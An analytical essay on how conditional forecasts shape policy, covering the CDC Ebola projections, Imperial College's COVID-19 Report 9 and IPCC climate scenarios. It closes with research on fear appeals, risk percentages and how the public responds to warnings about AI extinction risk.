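By the end of August 2014, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 2,914 cases of Ebola. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) describe a spreadsheet model they built for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to estimate how many more would follow. In the model, patients in hospitals or Ebola treatment units infect fewer than one other person each, on average. So do patients who stay at home or in the community with precautions, including safe burial if they die. Patients at home without effective isolation infect more people and keep the epidemic growing. The model for Liberia starts with only about 18% of patients in treatment or safely isolated.

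If nothing changed, the two countries would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015. Meltzer and colleagues estimated that the true number of cases was 2.5 times the reported number, or about 1.4 million. But if about 70% of patients were in treatment or safely isolated by late December, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January.

They also estimated how delay would affect the epidemic. If treatment units began to expand on 23 September, the epidemic would peak at 1,335 new reported cases a day. Starting a month later would raise the peak to 4,178. With a two-month delay, there would be 10,184 new cases a day on 20 January, when the model ends.

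The no-action figure is so large because cases compound. The model projected 8,000 reported cases by 30 September, and doubling every 20 days turns 8,000 into about 390,000 by 20 January. Liberia's faster growth probably accounts for the rest of the 550,000. If cases doubled every 30 days instead, the total would be about 106,000. Meltzer and colleagues warned that it might be better to project no more than about three months ahead, but their January projection was for a date nearly five months after their latest data.

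The epidemic ended in 2016 with about 28,600 reported cases, including those in Guinea, which the projection had left out. It is fairer to compare this total with the projection of 550,000 than with the often-cited 1.4 million, which includes unreported cases. As a forecast of what would happen, 550,000 was 19 times too high, but CDC hadn't offered it as one. The paper calls its higher projections "very unlikely" once the promised aid arrived.

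### Did the projection bring the aid?

CDC published the projection on 23 September. Sheridan (2014) put the larger figure in the headline, *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015*, and explained in the first sentence that it was a worst case. CDC's director, Tom Frieden, emphasised the alternative, telling reporters that a surge in effort "can break the back of the epidemic", according to Live Science's *Ebola Epidemic*.

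The published figure came too late to explain the first large American commitment, which is mentioned in the paper as a recent announcement. Officials may have seen earlier estimates, since CDC had set up its modelling team on 4 August. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues write in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that US officials recommended a rapid increase in aid based on the projections "and other factors", including a United Nations assessment of needs. By March 2015, ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion.

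This account comes from the modellers themselves, who claim only a modest influence. Governments also had other reasons to act, including the arrival of an Ebola patient in the United States.

The account doesn't separate the effects of the 1.4 million figure and the comparison, and probably nobody could. The large number gave distant governments a reason to care. But they needed the comparison to learn that treatment units and safe burials, which health workers already knew how to provide, could end the epidemic, and that waiting a month would roughly triple its peak. An official who saw only the 1.4 million figure could have concluded that it was too late to help.

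### COVID-19: Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published projections for the new coronavirus in *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). The team simulated individual people who could infect one another at home, at school, at work and in the community. Their main assumptions were that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infections would be fatal.

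They compared two strategies with doing nothing. *Mitigation* slows the epidemic and protects the people most at risk, but lets the virus spread through the population. *Suppression* brings the average number of people each patient infects below one, so that cases fall.

| Policy | Deaths, Great Britain | Deaths, United States | Peak need for critical care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures, and no change in people's behaviour | 510,000 | 2.2 million | over 30 times the supply |
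| Best mitigation | about 250,000 | 1.1–1.2 million | at least 8 times emergency capacity |
| Suppression, over two years | 5,600–120,000 | no figure given | 0.2 to 3.4 times emergency capacity (Britain) |

The best mitigation package isolated people with symptoms, quarantined their households and kept the over-70s away from others. The range for suppression is wide because it covers different packages, rates of spread and thresholds for acting. The projection was 5,600 to 48,000 deaths if the government used every measure in the model, including school closures, and 44,000 to 120,000 if it left schools open. Suppression would also be an enormous burden, since the whole population might have to keep its distance at least two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived, which could take 18 months or more.

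### How the British government changed course

Evidence from the UK's public inquiry suggests that the 510,000 figure did not frighten the government into a lockdown. The fullest account is *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2023). Ferguson was a member of SAGE, the group of scientists that advises the government in emergencies, and he describes officials who had similar projections well before Report 9 and didn't act on them.

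According to a paper that SAGE considered on 3 March, demand for hospital beds in the reasonable worst case would greatly exceed supply however well mitigation worked. A week later, Ferguson asked officials from the prime minister's office whether they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. He thought they were treating the projections as unlikely to come true. On 11 March, mitigation was still the stated strategy in a SAGE paper for the health department, according to a document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

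The change came on 13 March, when Ferguson asked the representatives of NHS England, which runs the health service, whether it could cope with the number of patients expected under any of the mitigation plans. They said no, which he had never heard them say at a SAGE meeting. The next day, the government's chief scientific adviser asked for slides comparing mitigation with suppression, and Ferguson believes that senior ministers saw them on 15 March. By the time Report 9 came out on the afternoon of 16 March, he thought the decision had essentially been made.

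Minutes in another UK Covid-19 Inquiry document fit this account. They record the government's emergency committee concluding on 16 March that further action should follow "on the basis of the NHS capacity model".

The government, then, seems to have acted on a comparison between the number of patients expected under mitigation and the number of beds available to treat them. The projection of 510,000 deaths assumed that the government would do nothing, which ministers weren't considering. They were also influenced by new figures from intensive care units, which suggested that the epidemic was further advanced than anyone had thought, and by the strict measures that many other European countries had already imposed. Ferguson has an interest in how people remember these events, but his account reduces the importance of his own most famous paper.

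Suppression could have been among the options sooner. In a paper for SAGE on 25 February, Ferguson's team had modelled measures strong enough to achieve it. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, worried that these measures would push the epidemic into the winter, when hospitals are busiest. For the next two weeks SAGE asked mainly for options that would flatten the peak without causing a second one. Ferguson remembers no serious discussion at SAGE before late March or April of when a vaccine might arrive, although the case for suppression depended heavily on the answer. A comparison of policies is of little help if it leaves out the best one, which the advisers here had set aside early.

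The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) sums up the response as "too little, too late". The government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, the inquiry found that a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. That estimate also comes from modelling a scenario that didn't happen. A critic in UnHerd (2025) accuses the inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on how lockdowns affected mortality.

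### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A *self-defeating forecast* causes people to do something that makes it false. For example, in 2014 the CDC projected 1.4 million Ebola cases, donors paid for treatment units, the epidemic stayed far smaller, and people called the projection a failure. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, by Chretien, reviewed 66 studies and found that most forecasts had predicted many more cases than occurred.

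Strictly speaking, only an unconditional forecast can be made false by people's response to it. The projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases if nothing changed was never tested, because things did change. But anyone who predicts a disaster that doesn't arrive can claim that the warning prevented it, so this defence is weak unless some other part of the projection can be checked.

The best scenario to check against events is the one closest to what people actually did. In one of CDC's scenarios for Liberia, 55% of patients were in treatment or safely isolated in the month after 23 September. CDC later estimated that the real figure for roughly that period was also about 55%, with 20% in treatment units and 35% in community centres or similar settings. Transmission then fell, and Meltzer and colleagues quote an assessment that the predictions "closely matched" the course of the epidemic after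 effective intervention. This is good evidence for the model, though CDC produced both the scenario and the later estimate. Success wasn't guaranteed, since another model, in *Modeling the Impact of Interventions on an Epidemic of Ebola*, had suggested that contact tracing and better infection control would reduce cases but not stop the epidemic.

Even a forecast that assumes no action can be checked for a short time, before new measures take effect. When CDC published its projection, the World Health Organization had counted 5,864 cases in four countries. If that count had doubled every 20 days, it would have reached about 7,500 a week later, whereas the model projected 8,000 cases by then in Liberia and Sierra Leone alone. Because official counts lag behind events, this only weakly suggests that the projection was already too high.

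The suppression branch is the closest to what happened in Britain. Ferguson accepts that it underestimated deaths in the first wave, and he attributes this to the late start. The latest trigger in the model was 400 new intensive care cases in a week, and Britain had passed that by 22 March, the day before the lockdown. The virus also spread faster than the team had assumed. But the model overestimated how many intensive care beds patients would occupy at the peak, partly because patients spent less time in intensive care than expected. About 3% of infected people needed hospital treatment, compared with 4.4% in the model, but later estimates of the death rate were close to the model's 0.9%.

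Countries that did less can provide some evidence about the branches Britain avoided. Ferguson points to Bulgaria, which had largely lifted its restrictions by the autumn of 2020. Excess deaths in November and December came to 0.25% of the population, and another wave the following spring killed a further 0.2%. The total of 0.45% is slightly higher than in Report 9's mitigation branch, where 250,000 deaths would have been about 0.4% of Britain's population. Bulgaria differs from Britain, and the spring wave involved a more contagious variant, but its experience makes the mitigation figure hard to dismiss.

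### The branch in which nobody reacts

Neither no-action projection allowed for people protecting themselves. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) states that its projection assumed no additional interventions "or changes in community behavior". In Report 9, Ferguson and colleagues called such a future unlikely and expected significant spontaneous changes in behaviour, but left these changes out of the model. According to Ferguson, this was because nobody had a validated way to quantify them.

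Some critics call the no-action projection unnecessary or alarmist. Ferguson replies that modellers need one to measure the benefit of acting, and that his was probably optimistic in one respect, because it left out the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would have caused. His reply is partly fair, but a baseline for measuring the effect of a government's policy should leave out only the policy. If people would have stayed at home anyway, some of the deaths avoided are due to their own choices, not the policy.

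Suppose an epidemic would kill 500,000 people if nobody reacted, 300,000 if people protected themselves without government help, and 100,000 with a lockdown. The lockdown would save 200,000 lives, but a minister who used the first figure as the baseline would claim 400,000. Readers could make the same mistake with the Ebola figures. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) attributes the improvement since September to treatment units, home care kits, education and changes in behaviour. The gap between 550,000 and 28,600 therefore isn't the number of cases that foreign aid prevented, even if the model was exactly right.

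Projections can be just as frightening when they include voluntary behaviour. Steven Riley, a colleague of Ferguson's at Imperial, included it in a paper that SAGE considered on 16 March. In his model, people became more careful as the health service failed, which could stretch the epidemic out to 18 months. He also assumed that infections would be four to five times as deadly while hospitals were overwhelmed. He projected between 400,000 and 1.7 million deaths, and argued for suppression. Ferguson doubted that caution would prolong an epidemic so much, and says that the later waves in Bulgaria and elsewhere were too quick to support this.

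Leaving out voluntary caution probably didn't lead Britain to the wrong choice between mitigation and suppression. Projected peak demand was eight times emergency capacity, so voluntary caution would have had to cut the peak by seven-eighths for hospitals to cope. If the disease had been only a third as severe as the team assumed, demand would still have been more than twice capacity.

An unrealistic baseline does more harm when a government uses it to judge its own performance. On 29 March 2020, President Trump cited the projection of 2.2 million American deaths as he extended federal social distancing guidelines, and said that keeping the toll between 100,000 and 200,000 would mean the country had done a very good job. Almost any response looks good compared with 2.2 million deaths, so to judge this one, Americans would have needed projections for stricter and looser policies, all of which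 assumed that people would also take precautions on their own.

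## Climate scenarios without probabilities

The epidemic projections covered a period of months, in which each government had only a handful of decisions to make. Climate projections run to 2100 and beyond, so they depend on decades of decisions about energy and land, many of them by people who haven't been born yet. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, therefore reports warming separately for each of several *emissions scenarios*, without saying how likely the world is to follow any of them.

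A scenario starts as a story about population, technology and policy. Energy and economic modellers turn the story into a path of yearly figures for emissions and land use, and climate modellers work out how much those emissions would warm the planet. Nobody knows exactly how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide, or how much of it oceans and forests will keep absorbing, so the modellers report a range of warming. The result is a forecast conditional on the path, P(warming|path), with no estimate of how likely the path itself is, P(path).

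Researchers released seven new scenarios in 2026 for the IPCC's next report. The first results from the full climate models are due late in the year, but the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, has already run all seven through 841 versions of a simpler model. Three of the scenarios are shown here, with warming measured from the 1850–1900 average.

| Scenario | Assumption | Median warming in 2100 | 5–95% range |
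|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Governments cut emissions fast enough to have a good chance of staying below 2 °C | 1.8 °C | 1.3–2.7 °C |
| Medium | Governments keep the policies of 2025 and add none | 2.9 °C | 2.2–3.9 °C |
| High | Governments roll back their climate policies | 3.3 °C | 2.6–4.4 °C |

The choice of path matters even though the ranges overlap. Most of the uncertainty within each range is about the climate, which will be equally sensitive whichever path people take. If it is sensitive enough for the Low path to bring 2.7 °C, the Medium path would bring about 3.9 °C.

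### The dispute of 2001

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) presents 40 scenarios, which researchers produced with six computer models. It recommends scenarios for systems that are "inherently unpredictable" or very uncertain, and argues that nobody can assign a likelihood to any of the 40.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following May. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), he wanted experts to estimate how likely the different outcomes were. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), he argued that decision-makers would otherwise assign probabilities themselves, without the techniques experts have for controlling bias. He also thought that nobody could weigh a danger from its consequences alone. Slides by two scenario modellers, Van Vuuren and Riahi, illustrate this point with an asteroid that could destroy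 the Earth. People can't judge the risk it poses without knowing how likely it is to hit.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the 2000 scenarios, replied in July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. The climate's response to a tonne of CO2 is a fact about nature that scientists can narrow down, but emissions in 2080 depend on the choices of people, some of whom will have read the forecasts. On this view, a probability for an emissions path has no sound basis, and publishing one could mislead people into treating an open choice as settled.

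Nakicenovic developed the case further with Robert Lempert of the research organisation RAND and other colleagues in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert et al., 2004). They describe climate policy as a problem of *deep uncertainty*, in which people don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities to put into it, or the values by which to rank the results. They warn that decision-makers will believe whichever expert probabilities fit their own values and priorities. If so, official probabilities wouldn't cure the bias that worried Schneider, because people would choose among experts instead of making up their own numbers.

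The argument from choice is weaker than it seems. People often forecast other people's choices, including elections and wars, and some do it well. Nobody has a record of forecasting eighty years ahead, but that difficulty comes from the length of time and also applies to population growth and technology. The argument is much stronger when the forecast's reader is the one making the choice.

### Setting an emissions target

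Suppose the world's governments are choosing between the Medium and Low paths. The Low path would lead to about 1.1 °C less warming by 2100. Hausfather puts the chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 at about one in four on the Medium path, while on the Low path it should be close to zero. The governments can weigh these benefits against the cost of cutting emissions without knowing which path is more likely.

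If a panel of experts told governments that the Low path had a 10% chance, the figure would largely be a guess about what the governments themselves were about to do. If the governments then abandoned the target because it looked unrealistic, they would help make the forecast come true. For this decision, Grübler and Nakicenovic are right to leave the scenarios without probabilities.

They are less clearly right about a single country, which controls only a small part of the path. Some of what it needs to know hardly depends on what other countries do. Judging by Hausfather's figures, every 100 billion tonnes of CO2 adds roughly 0.05 °C between the Low and Medium paths and 0.04 °C between Medium and High. A country that avoided 50 billion tonnes over the century (somewhat more than the whole world emits in a year) would therefore prevent 0.02 to 0.03 °C of warming in either case. But preventing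 a fraction of a degree is probably worth more in a hotter world, and clean technology gets cheaper if other countries buy it too, so a finance minister would have some use for an estimate of how likely they are to do so.

There is little dispute that the governments also need probabilities for the climate's response. The Low scenario aims for a better than 66% chance of staying below 2 °C at all times, so its target depends on such a probability. Lempert and colleagues call these estimates valuable.

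### Building a sea wall

A coastal city has to live with whatever path the rest of the world takes. Suppose it is building a sea wall to last until 2150, and an extra metre of height costs $1 billion. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the extra metre prevents $8 billion of damage, in today's money, if warming passes 4 °C by 2150, and otherwise prevents none. (Real sea levels lag behind temperature and depend heavily on the ice sheets.)

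| Path | Chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 | Expected saving from the extra metre |
|---|---|---|
| Low | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Medium | 25% | $2 billion |
| High | 60% | $4.8 billion |

The extra metre is worth its cost on only two of the three paths. An engineer who gives the paths equal chances expects it to save about $2.3 billion and builds it. Another, who assigns 70% to Low, 25% to Medium and 5% to High, expects it to save about $0.7 billion and doesn't build it. The city therefore can't decide from the conditional forecasts alone, which is consistent with Schneider's argument.

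Readers do judge the likelihoods themselves, as he expected. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, report that users sometimes pick out a few scenarios or assume that all are equally likely. In this example, that assumption alone would change the height of the wall. Detlef van Vuuren, a co-author of their expert assessment, also led the paper that describes the 2026 scenarios and gives no probabilities for them. People still want such probabilities, as the title of the EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) shows.

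Lempert and colleagues have a good method for the city, which starts with the possible walls and works backwards. They would look for a plan that does reasonably well on many paths, find the futures in which it does badly, and ask how likely those futures would have to be before another plan became better. If the city considers only the Low and Medium paths, the extra metre pays for itself if Medium has at least a 50% chance. An engineer who puts Medium at 60% and a colleague who puts it at 90% would both build it, so they don't need to settle their disagreement.

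The method also encourages the city to look for a hedge, such as foundations strong enough to carry a higher wall later. It still needs probabilities, because someone has to judge whether Medium is more or less than 50% likely. Lempert and colleagues accept that the conventional approach, which estimates probabilities first and then chooses, is probably more useful where there are few opportunities to hedge. The city would have few if the ground were too soft for the wall to be raised later.

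### How a worst case became business as usual

RCP8.5 is the best-known example of readers supplying a probability of their own. The scenario dates from 2011, after a decade when global emissions grew by 30%. In it, emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, explains that the scenario's developers chose it to represent the high end of scenarios without climate policy, at around the 90th percentile. But many people presented it as "business as usual", the most likely future if governments did nothing. The paper attributes this partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

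This supports Schneider, with one reservation. Rough information about where RCP8.5 stood among the scenarios existed but did not reach readers, and a published probability might not have reached them either. Still, it would have been harder to call a scenario the most likely one if its developers had given it a 10% chance.

In *Emissions*, a comment published in *Nature* in January 2020, Hausfather and Peters told researchers to stop using the worst case as the most likely outcome and argued that more realistic baselines make for better policy. Scientific American reported that they also worried an unreasonable scenario could make the Paris Agreement's goals look less achievable than they are. An exaggerated baseline could therefore encourage fatalism instead of caution.

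The climate scientist Michael Mann published a critical reply the same day, *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), which contrasted the 3 °C that Hausfather expected from business as usual with the 3 to 5 °C usually cited from IPCC projections. Gavin Schmidt, in *BAU wow wow* (2020) on the climate science blog RealClimate, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but found the change "just not very substantive". That seems too dismissive, because a city that mistakes a 90th-percentile path for the most likely one will overspend on its flood wall, and a government that makes the same mistake will overestimate what its policies have achieved.

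Hausfather and colleagues have estimated the size of the second error. The old scenarios without climate policy averaged about 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, and a preliminary version of the Medium scenario gave 2.8 °C. This suggests that policy and cheaper technology have taken about 0.7 °C off expected warming, though Hausfather and colleagues admit that nobody can know the true baseline. Someone who used RCP8.5 as the baseline would have claimed a reduction of 1.7 °C. People could make the same mistake with the no-action projections for Ebola and COVID-19. Liebreich goes further in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, arguing that China's 2006 energy-saving target should have ruled the scenario out before anyone published it. He also cites a 2017 paper which found that the world doesn't have enough recoverable coal to follow it.

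### The scenarios of 2025 and 2026

The design of the new scenarios went out for public discussion in January 2025 and appeared in final form in April 2026 as *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. In it, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) call the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "implausible" because renewable energy has become cheap, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. The new High path emits about half as much CO2 as SSP5-8.5 between 2024 and 2100.

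They also try to prevent the old misreading by writing that High is "not a 'business-as-usual' scenario" and that readers shouldn't treat Medium as the most likely one. They still give no probabilities, arguing that these would require subjective judgments that many researchers don't share. Yet they define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect the highest and lowest paths to be less likely than those in between. This roughly ranks the scenarios by probability, which is a small concession to Schneider. Hausfather makes another when he says that governments will probably keep strengthening their policies, which implies that emissions are more likely to end up below the Medium path than above it.

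The scenarios, including High, assume that climate change does no harm to economies or farming, a condition readers could easily miss. The modellers leave this harm out so that researchers who use the scenarios to study it don't count it twice. Van Vuuren and colleagues point out that the assumption matters most for High, where the harm would be greatest. After more than 3 °C of warming, the damage, or people's fear, might prevent emissions from staying so high.

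Nobody has refuted the projection of how much warming RCP8.5's emissions would cause, although President Trump posted when the scenario was retired that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Hausfather ran the same emissions through his current model and got 4.9 °C by 2100. Only the probability that people would emit so much had changed. Hausfather told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was "a reasonable criticism" that people had too often read the scenario as business as usual.

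Even with a lower top scenario, warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 if the climate proves very sensitive, according to the World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer*. *New Global Climate Scenarios* (2026), from the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency (PBL), finds no reason yet for the Netherlands to replace its national climate scenarios, because both their upper and lower bounds remain possible.

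### Who needs the probability of the condition

Forecasts of other catastrophes have the same two kinds of reader. A country with no large AI company is in the same position as the coastal city. To decide how much to spend on emergency food stocks and backup power, it needs the probability of rapid AI progress. Suppose it accepts the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecasts for 2050, which are 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, and assumes that progress will be one or the other. Its estimate of the risk would then be 3% if it gave rapid progress a 50% chance, and 4.6% if it gave rapid progress a 90% chance.

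Many governments are in both positions. The ministry that negotiates emissions cuts can concentrate on the difference between Medium and Low, but the ministry that builds sea walls has to consider how likely the negotiations are to fail. A government that promises the Low path and builds for the Medium one may be embarrassed, because it seems to doubt its own promise. But if planners assumed success to avoid that embarrassment, the coast would be exposed if the negotiations failed.

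Telling people how likely a path is can also change what they do about it. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, regard people's responses to information as largely unpredictable, and suggest combining conditional probabilities with scenarios. Forecasters could follow this advice by publishing the risk on each path first, then a separate, dated estimate of how likely each path is. City engineers could combine the risks with the path probabilities, negotiators could use the risks alone, and forecasters could revise the path probabilities after an election or a treaty without redoing the risk estimates.

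## Experiments on how people respond to risk numbers and remedies

A government that receives a separate forecast for each policy might choose more carefully than one that receives a single average, or it might notice only the most frightening number. Experiments can test this by randomly assigning readers different versions of the same warning. Researchers have tested parts of this question, sometimes on the kind of officials who would have to act on such a warning.

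### Officials given percentages instead of words

Many people who work in intelligence worry that percentages make a guess look rigorous, and so make officials too ready to act on it. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them American officers at about the rank of colonel.

In one survey, 199 officials read about a plan to rescue three hostages from Islamic State in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound and that, if so, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% instead of those words. On a seven-point scale, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, while support for waiting for more information was 3.14 and 4.11. Each gap is about half a standard deviation, a measure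 of how much individual answers vary.

Another 208 officials judged the raid, a drone strike, and a plan to aid local forces, with odds that ranged from poor to good. Across all scenarios, percentages lowered support by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.49). But when these officials saw the raid with the same odds of 65% and 80%, percentages lowered their support by 0.92 points, repeating the earlier finding for that scenario. Among 1,458 members of the public, percentages lowered support by an average of 0.45 points across all scenarios.

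Friedman and colleagues leave open why percentages made people hesitate. Perhaps officials are more likely to combine two probabilities when they are given as numbers rather than words. The chance that the hostages are in the compound and come out alive is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%, which is only slightly better than even, though each phrase sounds encouraging on its own.

The two versions may also have conveyed different levels of risk. The percentage version gave a 35% chance of killing or wounding civilians, while the other called this "unlikely". According to earlier research that Friedman and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. The officials who saw percentages may have been more careful simply because their raid looked more dangerous.

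In all these scenarios, the careful choice is to hold back, but with AI it often isn't. An official who reacts to percentages by opposing every proposal and asking for more evidence might oppose a halt to AI training, and training would continue in the meantime.

Officials had more trouble producing percentages themselves. The 208 officials also answered 35 questions such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Those who answered in percentages had accuracy scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, largely because they were overconfident. The problem was concentrated among the weakest forecasters and may be easy to reduce. In a later study of 1,894 national security officials, Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found that two minutes of training improved their probability judgments. Such training could help a minister who is given forecasts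 with and without a treaty, because the minister still has to judge how likely other countries are to comply.

### Threats with and without a remedy

Health campaigners often use *fear appeals*, messages that describe a danger to persuade people to act on it. Psychologists disagree about whether these messages persuade people who doubt that the remedy works or that they can carry it out.

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined results from 248 samples totaling more than 27,000 people. The overall effect was *d* = 0.29, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The average person who saw the more frightening message was therefore more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 for messages that included a statement about the remedy and 0.21 for messages that didn't.

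Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had been more sceptical of threats. They included only experiments that varied the threat and the remedy independently and then measured what people did, which left six studies. A threat changed behaviour only when people had high confidence in the remedy (d = 0.31). They advise campaigners not to use threats unless a pilot study shows that the campaign raises this confidence.

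The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Tannenbaum and colleagues count attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour, and people can change their attitudes without changing their behaviour. Their figures of 0.43 and 0.21 also come from different campaigns, which may differ in other ways. Peters and colleagues' method avoids this second problem, but their review covers only six studies.

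Leaving the remedy out of a message is also different from saying that it doesn't work. Someone who reads a frightening message about tetanus probably already knows there is a vaccine. In one small experiment that Tannenbaum and colleagues include, a threatening message about HIV strengthened people's intentions to protect themselves when they were told that condoms prevent infection (d = 0.76), but not when they were told that infection is possible even with a condom (d = −0.19).

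Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked at 158 comparisons and found an average effect of 0.23 even for messages that cast doubt on the remedy. Messages that said the remedy works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't mention whether it works. Telling people they could carry it out made no difference (0.29 with this reassurance and 0.31 without). But few experiments have varied the two reassurances separately, so it is too early to conclude that people's confidence in their ability to carry out a remedy doesn't matter.

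Unlike a bare "20%", a policy-relative forecast such as "5% with a slowdown and 25% without" includes a remedy, so this research is a reason to expect it to move people more. The evidence is indirect because about 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's review concern health, and half the samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22. Participants were mostly making decisions about their own behavior, such as smoking and condom use, rather than a country's laws. The messages also tend to present a remedy as effective without specifying how effective it is. A minister who learns that a hotline network would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe from 5.2% to 3.75% might be encouraged or disappointed by the size of the reduction.

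Forecasters probably can't make up for a missing remedy by sounding more alarmed. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared very frightening messages with moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed it, and the extra fear had no measurable effect (d = −0.05).

Environmental messages are a closer parallel to AI than messages about smoking, because one person's actions barely change the outcome for either AI or the environment. Their average effects are less encouraging, though. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 for messages about the environment and society, with a wide margin of error. Bigsby and Albarracín, who didn't count changes in attitudes, found 0.06, the smallest effect for any of their ten topics. So frightening messages may change what people think about the environment more than what they do. Neither average separates hopeful messages from hopeless ones,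 so we can't tell whether offering a remedy helps as much here as in health campaigns.

### Warnings about AI

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim, made by critics such as Shendruk, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

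The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, as critics had feared they would. People considered present harms more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and for a petition, but their main article reports no results for either. They list no measure of resignation.

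*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people at Harvard in March 2026, who answered the same questions before and after an hour-long event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They gave the conditional probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

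The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%. This doesn't look like resignation, but a fatalist could agree that a danger deserves priority and still expect every measure to fail. Also asking respondents how likely catastrophe is if governments *do* intervene would have helped, because a fatalist wouldn't expect intervention to lower the probability.

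The survey is also weak evidence of the event's effect. It had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and one of the two researchers was the speaker whose arguments were being tested. Some people may have raised their answers because they sensed what he wanted to hear.

Campaigners have found it hard to mobilise people around extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about extinction performed worst in every demographic group, and messages about risks to jobs and children performed best. In polls, around 60% of people say they worry about losing control of AI, but they rank AI well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment, which helps to explain why concern isn't enough to mobilise them.

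Trippenbach and colleagues think that people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing the message. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from the theory behind this idea, using samples that included 89 with messages about death, and the data supported none of them. A better explanation may be that extinction is hard to relate to everyday life and offers people no obvious remedy. A parent can take a chatbot away from a child but can't negotiate a treaty on superintelligence. (The "more than 10%" warning of September 2026 was an exception, perhaps because of the hack that came before it.)

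If the ranking of messages is right, campaigners might win stricter rules for AI without mentioning a probability of doom. But legislators who acted on fears about jobs and children wouldn't necessarily choose the rules that do most to prevent extinction.

### What practitioners say

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the forecasting field for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They write that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help them judge whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking how forecasts about AI would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

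Officials who used such forecasts wouldn't necessarily become more cautious, though. According to the same review, a government official and a venture capitalist can accept identical forecasts and still disagree about what to do, because they may weigh security against innovation differently.

Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, similarly said at a conference in June 2026 that officials who manage disasters should judge their success by the "harm avoided", such as the difference between 100,000 deaths and 4,000 (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). An official who uses that standard needs at least two forecasts, one for if they act and one for if they don't. At the same session, Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), urged researchers to start from policymakers' questions instead of the academic literature.

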